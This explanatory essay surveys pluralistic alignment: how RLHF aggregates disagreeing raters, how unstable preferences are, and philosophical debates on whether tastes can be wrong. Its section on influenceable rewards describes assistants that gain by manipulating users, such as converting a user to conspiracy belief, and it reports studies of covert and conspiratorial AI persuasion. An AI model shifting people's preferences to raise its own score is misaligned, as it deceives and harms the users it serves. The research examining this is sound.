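Ranking replies by the low end of their scores gives the most weight to the people who like a reply least. If the religious reply has an average score of 2 and a spread of 1, its first percentile is about −0.3. A bland reply with an average of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5 has a first percentile of about 0.3, so it ranks higher even though people like it less on average. This caution makes sense for instructions that could hurt someone but is harder to justify for a prayer.

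*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes keeping several reward functions, each representing a coherent viewpoint. The share of functions that score response A above response B should match the share of people who prefer A. The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group, but must still decide which function to follow for a given user.

### Three aims of pluralistic alignment

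In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways an AI system could respect disagreement. In their definitions, x is the user's request and y is an answer.

**Showing the range of views** (*Overton pluralism*). The model's output should cover W(x), the set of all reasonable answers. A reply to the message about loss might mention both prayer and time. Deciding which answers are reasonable requires a value judgment. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support, but a low threshold can make fringe views look more respectable than they are, and a high one can exclude the views of a small faith. A mourner may also not want a list of options.

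Under **steerable pluralism**, a model's answer M(x, a) to a prompt x should faithfully reflect a given perspective a. If a user says she is a devout Catholic, the model's reply should suit her faith. Someone has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt, and a broad label can lead it to give a stereotyped answer.

**Matching population shares** (*distributional pluralism*). The model should give each answer as often as a chosen population G would:

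P(model answers y to x) = P(a member of G answers y to x)

Matching the shares of opinion in a population requires choosing the population, and it treats an opinion's popularity as a reason to express it, even if the opinion is harmful. This method is better suited to simulating a survey than to consoling someone, because it doesn't necessarily give people what they want.

Proportional influence can also conflict with majority rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that every rule in a family of population-proportional rules violates pairwise majority consistency, except in a limiting case.

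Training can bring a model's answers closer to the shares of people who hold each view. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports training a small Llama model on American opinion polls. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and people's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

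### How often people agree

A single score does little harm where people largely agree. If everyone ranks the same reply first, Borda count, Nash learning and methods that protect the worst-off all select it. Brodkey and colleagues proved that their method's distortion approaches 1 for any group that shares a favourite reply, provided the limit on changing the starting model allows that reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that reward learning ranks replies by average utility even when people disagree, if their deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every reply.

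Estimates of agreement vary with the task. *TaP* (2025) reports that human raters agreed on nearly 80% of comparisons in its dataset and cites a range of 60% to 75% elsewhere. The same average can come from different patterns of disagreement. Leaving ties aside, two randomly chosen raters would agree about 80% of the time if raters split 89 to 11 on every pair of replies, or if they were unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly split on the other 40%. In the second case, a single score would not match many raters' preferences on the evenly split pairs.

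*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found such variation for open-ended questions. It had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of replies. They often disagreed, and the amount of disagreement differed widely from pair to pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that even trained raters could not confidently choose between some replies. Its reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as formatting when trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences.

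In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three people estimate how ten others would split on each of 150 pairs of responses from six datasets. In 106 of the pairs, the prompt had more than one acceptable answer. An existing reward model's predictions correlated with the estimated splits at 0.57 for those pairs and 0.80 for the rest.

The researchers then trained a new version that required a larger gap in scores where people were likely to agree. For each training pair, they had a language model give ten simulated judgments and calculated

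margin = |k − 5| / 5

where k is the number of judgments for one of the replies. A unanimous verdict gives a margin of 1 and an even split gives 0. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 for the others. The method still produces one score per reply, but the gap between two scores now says more about how many people would prefer each.

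## Experiments on how stable one person's preferences are

When the religious reply to the message about loss wins 73% of comparisons, a developer can find out whether people waver or firmly disagree by asking the same people twice. A person's two answers will differ in 39% of cases (2 × 0.73 × 0.27) if everyone wavers, with a 73% chance of picking the religious reply each time, and will never differ if everyone's mind is made up. Two randomly chosen people disagree 39% of the time in both situations, so a developer can't tell which situation applies by comparing only different people's answers.

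A person may answer the same question differently next month, which limits how long a dataset stays useful. She may also answer differently on the same day if the developer changes the wording, the order of the answer choices or the type of question. In that case, her answers partly reflect the design of the questionnaire. Using an AI system may also change what she wants, so a system can look successful by changing people's preferences without serving them any better.

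### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Social scientists studied these problems long before language models existed, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position*. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to be answering at random. They apparently had no opinion but gave an answer anyway, and researchers now call such an answer a *non-attitude*. Later work suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

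The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported another kind of inconsistency in 1971. They showed people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win, and asked them to choose one and to price each. Many people chose the bet with the likelier win but put a higher price on the other. This is a *preference reversal*, in which a person's preference depends on whether she chooses between the options or puts a number on each.

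In a 1995 review of such findings, Slovic argued that people often form a *constructed preference* when asked, based on whatever considerations stand out at the time, rather than reporting a complete ranking they already have. For example, people choose differently when they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they read that it has a 10% mortality rate.

A rater who has never thought about what to say to the bereaved may click on either reply to the message about loss, in which case her click expresses a non-attitude. Another rater may care both about comforting people and about not presuming that a stranger is religious, and may choose based on whichever comes to mind first. Her preference is constructed, but it reflects things she cares about.

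### Ratings that contradict rankings

Developers collect feedback as ratings of single replies and as choices between two replies. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two methods on 500 pairs of replies. Some workers rated each reply from 1 to 7, and others picked the better of the two or called them equal. The two methods gave different verdicts for about 59% of the pairs.

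Most of these conflicts were mild. The two methods picked opposite winners for only 14% of the pairs. For another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Different workers gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the conflict is disagreement between people, and the study does not measure how often one person contradicts herself. Agreement was still poor. The two methods matched on 41% of the pairs, and would have matched on 33% by chance, given each method's shares of ties and wins.

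Whether people rated or compared replies also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared these picks with another model's replies, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39%. When people rated the replies instead, the rating-trained model did slightly better.

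### Repeated judgments by the same person

Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM data for participants who had scored the same reply to the same message more than once. They found 44 cases in which a participant's scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, and they sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | Example of a reply | One person's scores | Share of the 44 cases |
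|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no real preference) | A standard greeting in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference (formed on the spot) | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact (a failure of the method, such as misreading) | A repetition of the user's own message | 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine preference (here, one not yet settled) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 | 2% |

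The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the table does not show that 57% of all ratings reflect no real preference. Their sorting also depends on their view of what people could have a preference about. They treated every inconsistency over greetings and similar exchanges as a non-attitude. This is plausible, but it means that most of the examples concern replies that developers need little help with.

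It is harder to say how common inconsistency is. In a wider search of PRISM for pairs of similar items scored by the same person, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). But the replies differed in more than half of those 136 pairs, so some of the differences in score may have been reasonable.

Researchers can repeat an item to test consistency over time, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or check whether a person takes a coherent position across several items about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to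 a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a version of it in different technical language.

There were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided that they were equivalent. Neither dataset covers the same people over several years, so the results are better evidence of momentary wavering and the effects of wording than of lasting changes of mind. None of these tests would detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

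### Removing inconsistent raters

If some people's answers are unreliable, a developer might simply discard them. To see what that would do, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings

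A value well below 1 means that she rates requests on the same theme similarly, while a value of 1 means that her ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests.

The more consistent half of the raters judged the requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether each request was harmful. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, flipped the verdict on 17 requests, or 18.6%. Drawing them only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11.

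Filtering therefore changes the result, but the experiment does not show that the change is an improvement. The formula measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, not whether that person would repeat them. For example, a rater may find it harmless to ask how to look up a neighbour's phone number but dangerous to ask how to follow him home unseen. Her ratings on privacy may vary more than those of someone who condemns both requests, even if she would give the same ratings next month.

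Filtering can also exclude some people's views. In this dataset, it would have removed the more permissive raters, so a developer trying to clean its data would have partly settled a dispute about what counts as harmful. It would probably not have removed many more women than men or conservatives than liberals, because demographic and political characteristics barely predicted inconsistency. But that analysis covered only 97 people, too few to rule out small effects or to show much about small minorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would produce a better reward model.

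### Secretly swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when a website misreports their choice. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's early preference data. After half of the comparisons, the website showed only one reply and asked the participant to explain the choice. Four times per person, it secretly showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

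The method comes from experiments on *choice blindness*, in which researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained why they had chosen a face they had not chosen.

Wu's participants missed the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, but their written reasons clearly supported the rejected reply in only 21%. In 42 trials, the reasons matched the swapped reply. In 69, they matched the reply the participants had really chosen, and in 71 they were too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). The participants noticed the swap in the remaining 18.

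Inattention could explain many of the other cases. A person who remembers why she picked a reply can write down her reasons without rereading the screen. Wu found that explanations of undetected swaps were as long as genuine explanations and took as long to write, but this would also be true if people wrote all of them carelessly. The replies may also have been hard to tell apart, since participants agreed with the preferences recorded in the original data only 56% of the time.

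In other cases, participants may not have objected to a swap because they trusted the website. It stated that the participant had chosen this reply, and she may have assumed that she had clicked on the wrong one. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had not objected to any swap described what had happened.

None of this shows that the original choices were unreliable. An ordinary labelling website would have recorded those choices correctly, and Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice. Earlier studies that Wu cites give stronger evidence that people construct preferences. In those studies, secret swaps influenced people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions.

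### Reward models trained on reversed choices

Wu also tested how much harm unreliable choices would do in training. Wu trained two small reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing the recorded preference in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. With 30% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies halved when about 16% of the preferences were reversed. The larger model's gap halved at 33%.

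The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures differ. If the religious reply wins 73% of comparisons, it scores 1 point higher than the other reply. Reversing 30% of the records at random would cut its win rate to 59% and the gap to 0.37. It would still score higher, and accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher. A developer that checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of information about how strongly people agree.

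Reversing 30% of the pairs did far more damage when Wu chose the pairs with the smallest gaps in score, where people are most likely to waver. But this test is harsher than ordinary wavering, because Wu reversed every preference in that group, while an indifferent person would reverse only about half.

AI judges may not solve this problem. Wu told 15 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, that they had chosen the reply they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the claim, while the others accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider it, the typical model gave in to this pressure 91% of the time.

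### What unstable answers still reveal

A person's answers can still be useful when they vary. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on her choices can be defensible. Averaging her choices over many occasions would recover the 75%, but it cannot remove an influence that shifts everyone's choices in the same direction. In an experiment from the 1970s that Wu describes, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost by almost four to one, although none of them mentioned its position. A developer can cancel out this effect by randomising the order of replies, but the effect of wording is harder to remove because every question has to be worded somehow.

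People's judgments are much steadier when one reply is clearly better. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) sometimes showed raters a reply that a model had written for a different request. The raters scored it below the reply shown with it more than 97% of the time. Unstable preferences should therefore do little harm when one reply is clearly better, and more when both are acceptable, as with the two condolence messages.

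Stable judgments can still be wrong. Hosking and colleagues had models write some replies assertively and others cautiously, and checked a sample for errors themselves. Raters missed more factual errors in the assertive replies. If that bias is stable, the raters will make the same mistakes when asked again.

Checking whether raters' preferences are stable need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of the items. If five people each judge 2,000 replies at 50 cents per judgment, the 500 extra judgments add $250 to a bill of $5,000. The developer can't use these repeats to learn about people it failed to recruit, but without them it can't tell whether two raters who disagree would each give the same answer if asked again.

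### Systems that gain from changing people's preferences

An AI system may also change the preferences it is scored on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice would then be content, but with the habits she had wanted help to avoid. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards satisfaction also rewards making a person easier to satisfy.

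Carroll and colleagues drop reinforcement learning's usual assumption of fixed rewards and let the score depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. If her state of mind at each step determines the score for that step, then

total score = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

where a is the system's action, θ is the person's state of mind when the system takes it, and R is the resulting score.

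In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The first exposure scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and he then values each further exposure at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0, while one, two and three exposures total −100, 0 and 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also proved more generally that, in simple cases with two possible states of mind, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause a change if the average long-run score after it can exceed the best possible without it.

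A system that plans less far ahead avoids some of these incentives but can gain others. Clickbait, for instance, gets attention immediately but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible aims and found a weakness in each.

| Whose judgment the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
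| The person at the end | Ignores the objections she had before she changed |
| The person at the start | Can hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
| The person she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that path |
| The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often leaves the system almost nothing it may do |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still allows quick tricks such as clickbait |
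| One version of her that the developer considers correct | Requires the developer to decide which version that is |
| Every possible version of her, all of whom must prefer the system's actions to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles judgment at the end, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Deciding which version of Alice has authority requires a philosophical argument as well as a formula. The examples use invented numbers and no human data, so they show that incentives to influence people in this way can exist, but not that a deployed system has acted on them.

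### How far AI systems shift people's opinions

AI systems can change people's minds in conversations about a set topic. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found across 18,978 conversations that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

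Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied cases like Bob's in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The models substantially raised belief when the researchers told them to promote the theory, and substantially lowered it when told to argue against it. Later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing the models to give only accurate information made promotion much less effective.

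An AI system has fewer chances to change people's views in ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own AI assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly gave some participants a version meant to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others kept the normal assistant for the next eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

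| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the participants with the persuasive version. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's assistant, which raised the share to 60% by the end. But lack of exposure cannot be the whole explanation, and a passing remark probably also persuades less than a sustained argument. Even if the entire effect came from that 60%, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

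The shifts can last when the conversation is about the topic itself. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant presented social media favourably to half of them, whose views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in everyday life, and the eight-week experiment supports him on politics. It is weaker evidence about Alice's situation. Users rarely mention basic income, but how much reassurance, detail or praise they want affects almost every conversation, so an assistant has many more chances to influence those preferences. The experiment also tested a fixed instruction, whereas a system trained on satisfaction could discover which changes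 in its users make them more satisfied. To measure that kind of influence, researchers would have to ask people what they want from an assistant before and after months of use, and compare their answers with those of people who used a different assistant.

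## Philosophical arguments on whether a subjective preference can be right or wrong

There may be no fact about whether the religious or the secular reply to the message about loss is better, but there is a fact about how many people prefer each one. If 55% of a company's users prefer the religious reply and the developer concludes that 40% do, the developer is wrong. The two questions are easy to confuse because a developer collects the same clicks for both.

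### Two senses of ground truth

A rating can be evidence about something that does not depend on what anyone thinks, such as whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine. It can also be evidence about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people in a country find a joke offensive. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* draws this distinction and works out what it implies for collecting feedback.

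For the dose, the developer should look for raters with medical knowledge and can test them on questions with known answers. If two of them disagree, at least one is wrong. For the joke, the developer needs raters who represent the community or are unusually good at predicting what others will find offensive. Screening these raters against the company's own answers would exclude some of the reactions the developer wants to measure. A majority verdict may be enough for the dose, but the developer should keep the percentages for the joke because the aim is to estimate how opinion is divided.

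The wording of the question also affects what a rater can be wrong about. A rater asked "Do you find this offensive?" reports only her own reaction, while one asked "Would most people find this offensive?" has to predict other people's reactions and may misjudge them.

Researchers have not always distinguished the two senses. Kirk and colleagues point to one page of an early OpenAI paper on summarisation that calls evaluating summaries subjective and also discusses disagreement as noise, which more labels might partly average out. Both descriptions can be true of the same data. Two people may disagree about a summary because one skipped a paragraph or because one prefers short summaries.

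### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to trust majorities. Suppose a question has one correct and one incorrect answer, and each judge independently has the same probability p of choosing the correct one. If p is above one half and the number of judges is odd, to avoid ties, the majority is more likely to be right the more judges there are, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

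Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than a single judge. For n judges,

P(majority is right) = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2

where k is the number of judges who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. With 41 judges the total is about 90%, and with 101 it is about 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 41 is right about 10% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse.

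Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they see the same misleading evidence. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer sounds more confident. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 41 is now right only about 75% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that figure any higher. This is a real risk for AI feedback, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters missed more factual errors in assertive replies.

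Now suppose that 60% of users prefer the religious reply to the message about loss, and the developer asks 41 users chosen at random. The same formula gives about 90%, but this is the probability that most of the 41 will side with the majority of users, not the probability that the religious reply is better. The minority here want a different reply, whereas people who voted for the wrong dose of medicine were mistaken, and the developer lost nothing by discarding their votes. Asking another 10,000 people would make the developer surer that the religious reply is more popular, but it would not make that reply serve the other 40% any better.

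The theorem requires a correct answer that exists independently of the vote. If a company defines the better reply as the one most of its raters choose, the majority is right by definition and a larger group is no more reliable. But the correct answer need not be an objective moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard constructed by a society is enough, as long as it existed before the vote. Forty-one people might therefore be good judges of whether a word breaks their community's existing norms. The mathematics can't establish which questions have a correct answer, and philosophers disagree about that.

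### Tastes beyond error

Many people believe that nobody can be wrong about matters of taste. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines a faultless disagreement as a case where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks Picasso was better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them, and neither seems to have reason to change her mind.

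Even on this view, some judgments of taste are mistaken. A man might say that Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling, another film star, only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A rater who misses the last line of a reply makes a similar mistake.

A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose Ann believes the religious reply is better and Ben believes it is not.

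1. If the religious reply is better, Ben believes something untrue.
2. If it is not better, Ann believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So either Ann or Ben has made a mistake.

Nothing in the argument depends on the subject, so it would apply equally to sardines.

One response is that Ann and Ben are not really disagreeing, because each is only reporting a preference. Kölbel objects that a belief about quality can be false while a belief about one's own preference is true. Someone may prefer Matisse on Monday and also believe that he is the better artist. By Wednesday, after seeing more paintings, she thinks her Monday belief about his quality was false, although she was right that she preferred him then. The two beliefs therefore can't have meant the same thing. Raters make this distinction too when they enjoy a flattering reply but don't think it was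 a good one.

Another response is that judgments of taste express feelings, which are neither true nor false. The philosopher A. J. Ayer held this view and accepted that people therefore cannot really dispute questions of value. Later versions, such as Simon Blackburn's, try to leave room for genuine disagreement. But once they do, the argument works without the word "true", because judging the religious reply to be better is a mistake if it is not better.

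Kölbel prefers to change the third step, so that a person is mistaken only if she believes something untrue *from her own perspective*. "The religious reply is better" can then be true from Ann's perspective and false from Ben's. He defends this by asking what people gain by treating disagreement as a sign of error. If two people count different numbers of chairs in a room, assuming that one of them is wrong gives them a reason to count again. But whether sardines are tasty depends partly on the eater, so he thinks it would be "crazy" to demand that everyone agree. Perspectives still have rules, so someone who calls chocolate ice cream delicious but never wants to eat it probably hasn't understood the word.

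This proposal makes it unclear what Ann and Ben still disagree about, since it treats each belief as true for the person who holds it. Wright reports that most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent. He once tried to save it by revising classical logic, but now argues that neither this method nor relativism succeeds. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, accepts that these disagreements have a special character but argues that they are compatible with ordinary facts about taste.

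A developer doesn't need to settle whether Ann and Ben hold beliefs whose truth is relative or merely have different preferences, because in either case the developer has no grounds for calling the less popular choice an error. It matters far more whether there is a standard by which both could be mistaken.

### Qualified judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), begins with the view that "all sentiment is right", because a feeling does not claim to match anything outside itself. He then observes that nobody really treats all tastes as equal. Nobody would take seriously a reader who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, alongside Milton. The idea that tastes are equal seems plausible only when the works are close in quality. Similarly, if a condolence message mocked the bereaved, hardly anyone would defend it as a matter of taste.

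Hume argues that beauty exists in the mind, but that certain qualities in objects naturally please people, and some people are better at noticing them. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both find it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Both tasters were right, though each had missed what the other noticed.

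For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, who have sound sense and a delicate taste, have practised and made comparisons, and are free from prejudice. A bereavement counsellor might notice that a kind-sounding reply implies that the mourner should have recovered by now. A rater who missed this may well agree once the counsellor points it out, which is some evidence that the counsellor perceived a fault and didn't merely have a different taste.

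Hume also expects a critic to adopt the point of view of the audience a work was made for. By that rule, a secular judge should disregard her own wish for a secular reply and ask how well the religious one would comfort a believer.

Hume raises the obvious objection himself: "But where are such critics to be found?" He answers that whether a critic has practice and is free from prejudice is a matter of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. Delicacy of taste is harder to establish this way, because if people recognise it by its approval of good works, they must already know which works are good. Hume relies on works that have pleased readers for centuries, such as Homer's, but no condolence message from an AI system has been tested in that way.

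Hume's own verdicts show that a confident judge can be wrong. He thought it as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison as to call Ogilby the equal of Milton, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has outlasted Addison's essays. He also dismissed the Quran as a "wild and absurd performance", which suggests that he did not always achieve the freedom from prejudice he recommended.

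Hume thinks even perfect judges could not settle every question of taste, because people differ blamelessly in temperament, age and custom. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person may prefer concise writing while another prefers rich writing. Hume calls such preferences innocent and thinks no standard can decide between them. His judges could reject a clumsy condolence message, but they might have no basis for choosing between a good religious one and a good secular one.

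### Idealised preferences

Another approach is to look for the standard within each person. Suppose a widower prefers a reply promising that his grief will be over in a month. If he knew the promise was baseless, he would probably not want it. What he would want with better information may be a better guide to what is good for him than what he wants now.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith examines a general theory of this kind, which he calls *idealizing subjectivism*. On this theory, something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after an idealising process, such as learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly or removing contradictions between her beliefs. The word "because" separates the theory from realism. A realist could agree that informed people would value good things, but on this theory things are good because informed people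 would value them.

The theory's main attraction is that it lets people be wrong about what to value without requiring any values beyond their own. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a robot without feelings. In another, Betty is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised she only wanted to impress a friend. In a third, Denny is about to buy a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save.

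Alfred's case is easy because he has a clear aim and a false belief about how to achieve it. In the other cases, we have to decide which influences improve a person's judgment and which distort it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist discovers that it would do the same to her. If being fully informed includes reading the novel, her ideal self is an egoist. If the novel is a kind of brainwashing, her ideal self should avoid it. She would approve of the change afterwards, but that doesn't show that the novel improved her judgment, because a brainwashed person might approve too.

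Philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count every response, as David Enoch notes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He challenges them to explain why they favor the responses people would have under ideal conditions. People trust a good watch over a guess because the time doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and the watch tracks it better. A theory that rejects independent facts about value cannot defend its ideal conditions this way.

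It is difficult to base the conditions for ideal reflection on a person's own attitudes. Her actual attitudes may be confused, and using her idealised attitudes is circular because the reflection is supposed to identify them. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical versions of a person have only the authority she decides to give them. A theory that bases value on ideal reflection also implies that someone who valued suffering, and still did so after such reflection, would be making no mistake by his own standards.

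Correcting false beliefs is the least controversial part of idealisation for a developer. A rater who wants accurate answers but unknowingly picks the reply with more errors would presumably want that choice corrected. The developer can test this by showing raters a fact-check and asking them to choose again. Predicting that a devout user would prefer the secular reply if she reflected for longer is much more speculative, and she might reasonably resent the prediction.

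### Moral realism

Realists hold that some value judgments are correct regardless of what anyone believes or would believe on reflection. This is hard to accept about taste in food. Kölbel objects that a realist about taste can't explain why people look for an error when they disagree about the number of chairs but not when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. Some realists reply that both people may have reasoned perfectly even though one of them reached a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling too, because a method that leads a fully informed person to a false belief doesn't seem flawless.

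Realism is more plausible about morality. Suppose a user asks whether he may frighten his dying mother into changing her will. Most people would think a rater who approves is mistaken, rather than someone with unusual tastes.

Enoch argues for moral realism from how people ought to settle conflicts. If two friends want to spend an afternoon together, and one prefers tennis while the other prefers a film, neither should insist on her choice just because she prefers it. They could take turns or toss a coin. But if one proposes tormenting a dog, the other may refuse to toss a coin, just as she may stand firm when she knows her friend has misread a map. If moral judgments were mere preferences, it would be unfair of her to stand firm about the dog.

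The argument works best against the view that moral judgments are exactly like tastes in films. Someone who thinks morality depends on human attitudes can reply that moral attitudes are a distinctive kind of attitude, one that includes an unwillingness to compromise on cruelty. That would explain why the friend may refuse to compromise, without requiring moral facts that are independent of everyone's attitudes.

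The most serious problem for realism is explaining how people could know moral facts. If these facts are independent of human attitudes and have no physical effects, it is hard to see why human judgments would match them. Realists need an answer before they can use the jury theorem, which assumes that judges are right more than half the time. In many societies, most people who had a say once accepted slavery, so polling more of them would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

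If harm is a matter of fact, developers have another reason to recruit a wide range of raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* cites the view that often only people in a particular situation can anticipate how a decision will hurt them. A rater who has lost a child may see that a cheerful reply is cruel, while nine other raters notice nothing wrong. On this view the nine have missed a real harm, and the developer should not simply let them outvote her.

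### Preferences that form or change

Idealisation has to start from existing preferences, but experiments suggest that people sometimes form a preference only when asked for one. Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program. An engineer could make the robot more intelligent and then check that the goal had not changed. Human beliefs, habits and feelings are tangled together, and there is no separate record of a person's values. Carlsmith therefore argues that idealising a person creates an answer rather than uncovering one.

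If a rater who is torn between the two condolence replies would choose the same one after any sensible period of reflection, that choice would still have a good claim to be her real preference. But she might choose the religious reply after talking to a chaplain and the secular one after talking to a counsellor, in which case she has no single reflective preference for the developer to discover. Idealisation is even less likely to reveal a preference in a rater who has no opinion about two standard greetings.

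Lasting preferences change too, and then it is unclear whether the earlier or the later ones should count. Often they don't conflict. A widower may want comfort tonight and, in six weeks, a list of offices to notify, and an assistant should give him each when he wants it. The choice is difficult when acting on one preference affects what the person can have or will want later.

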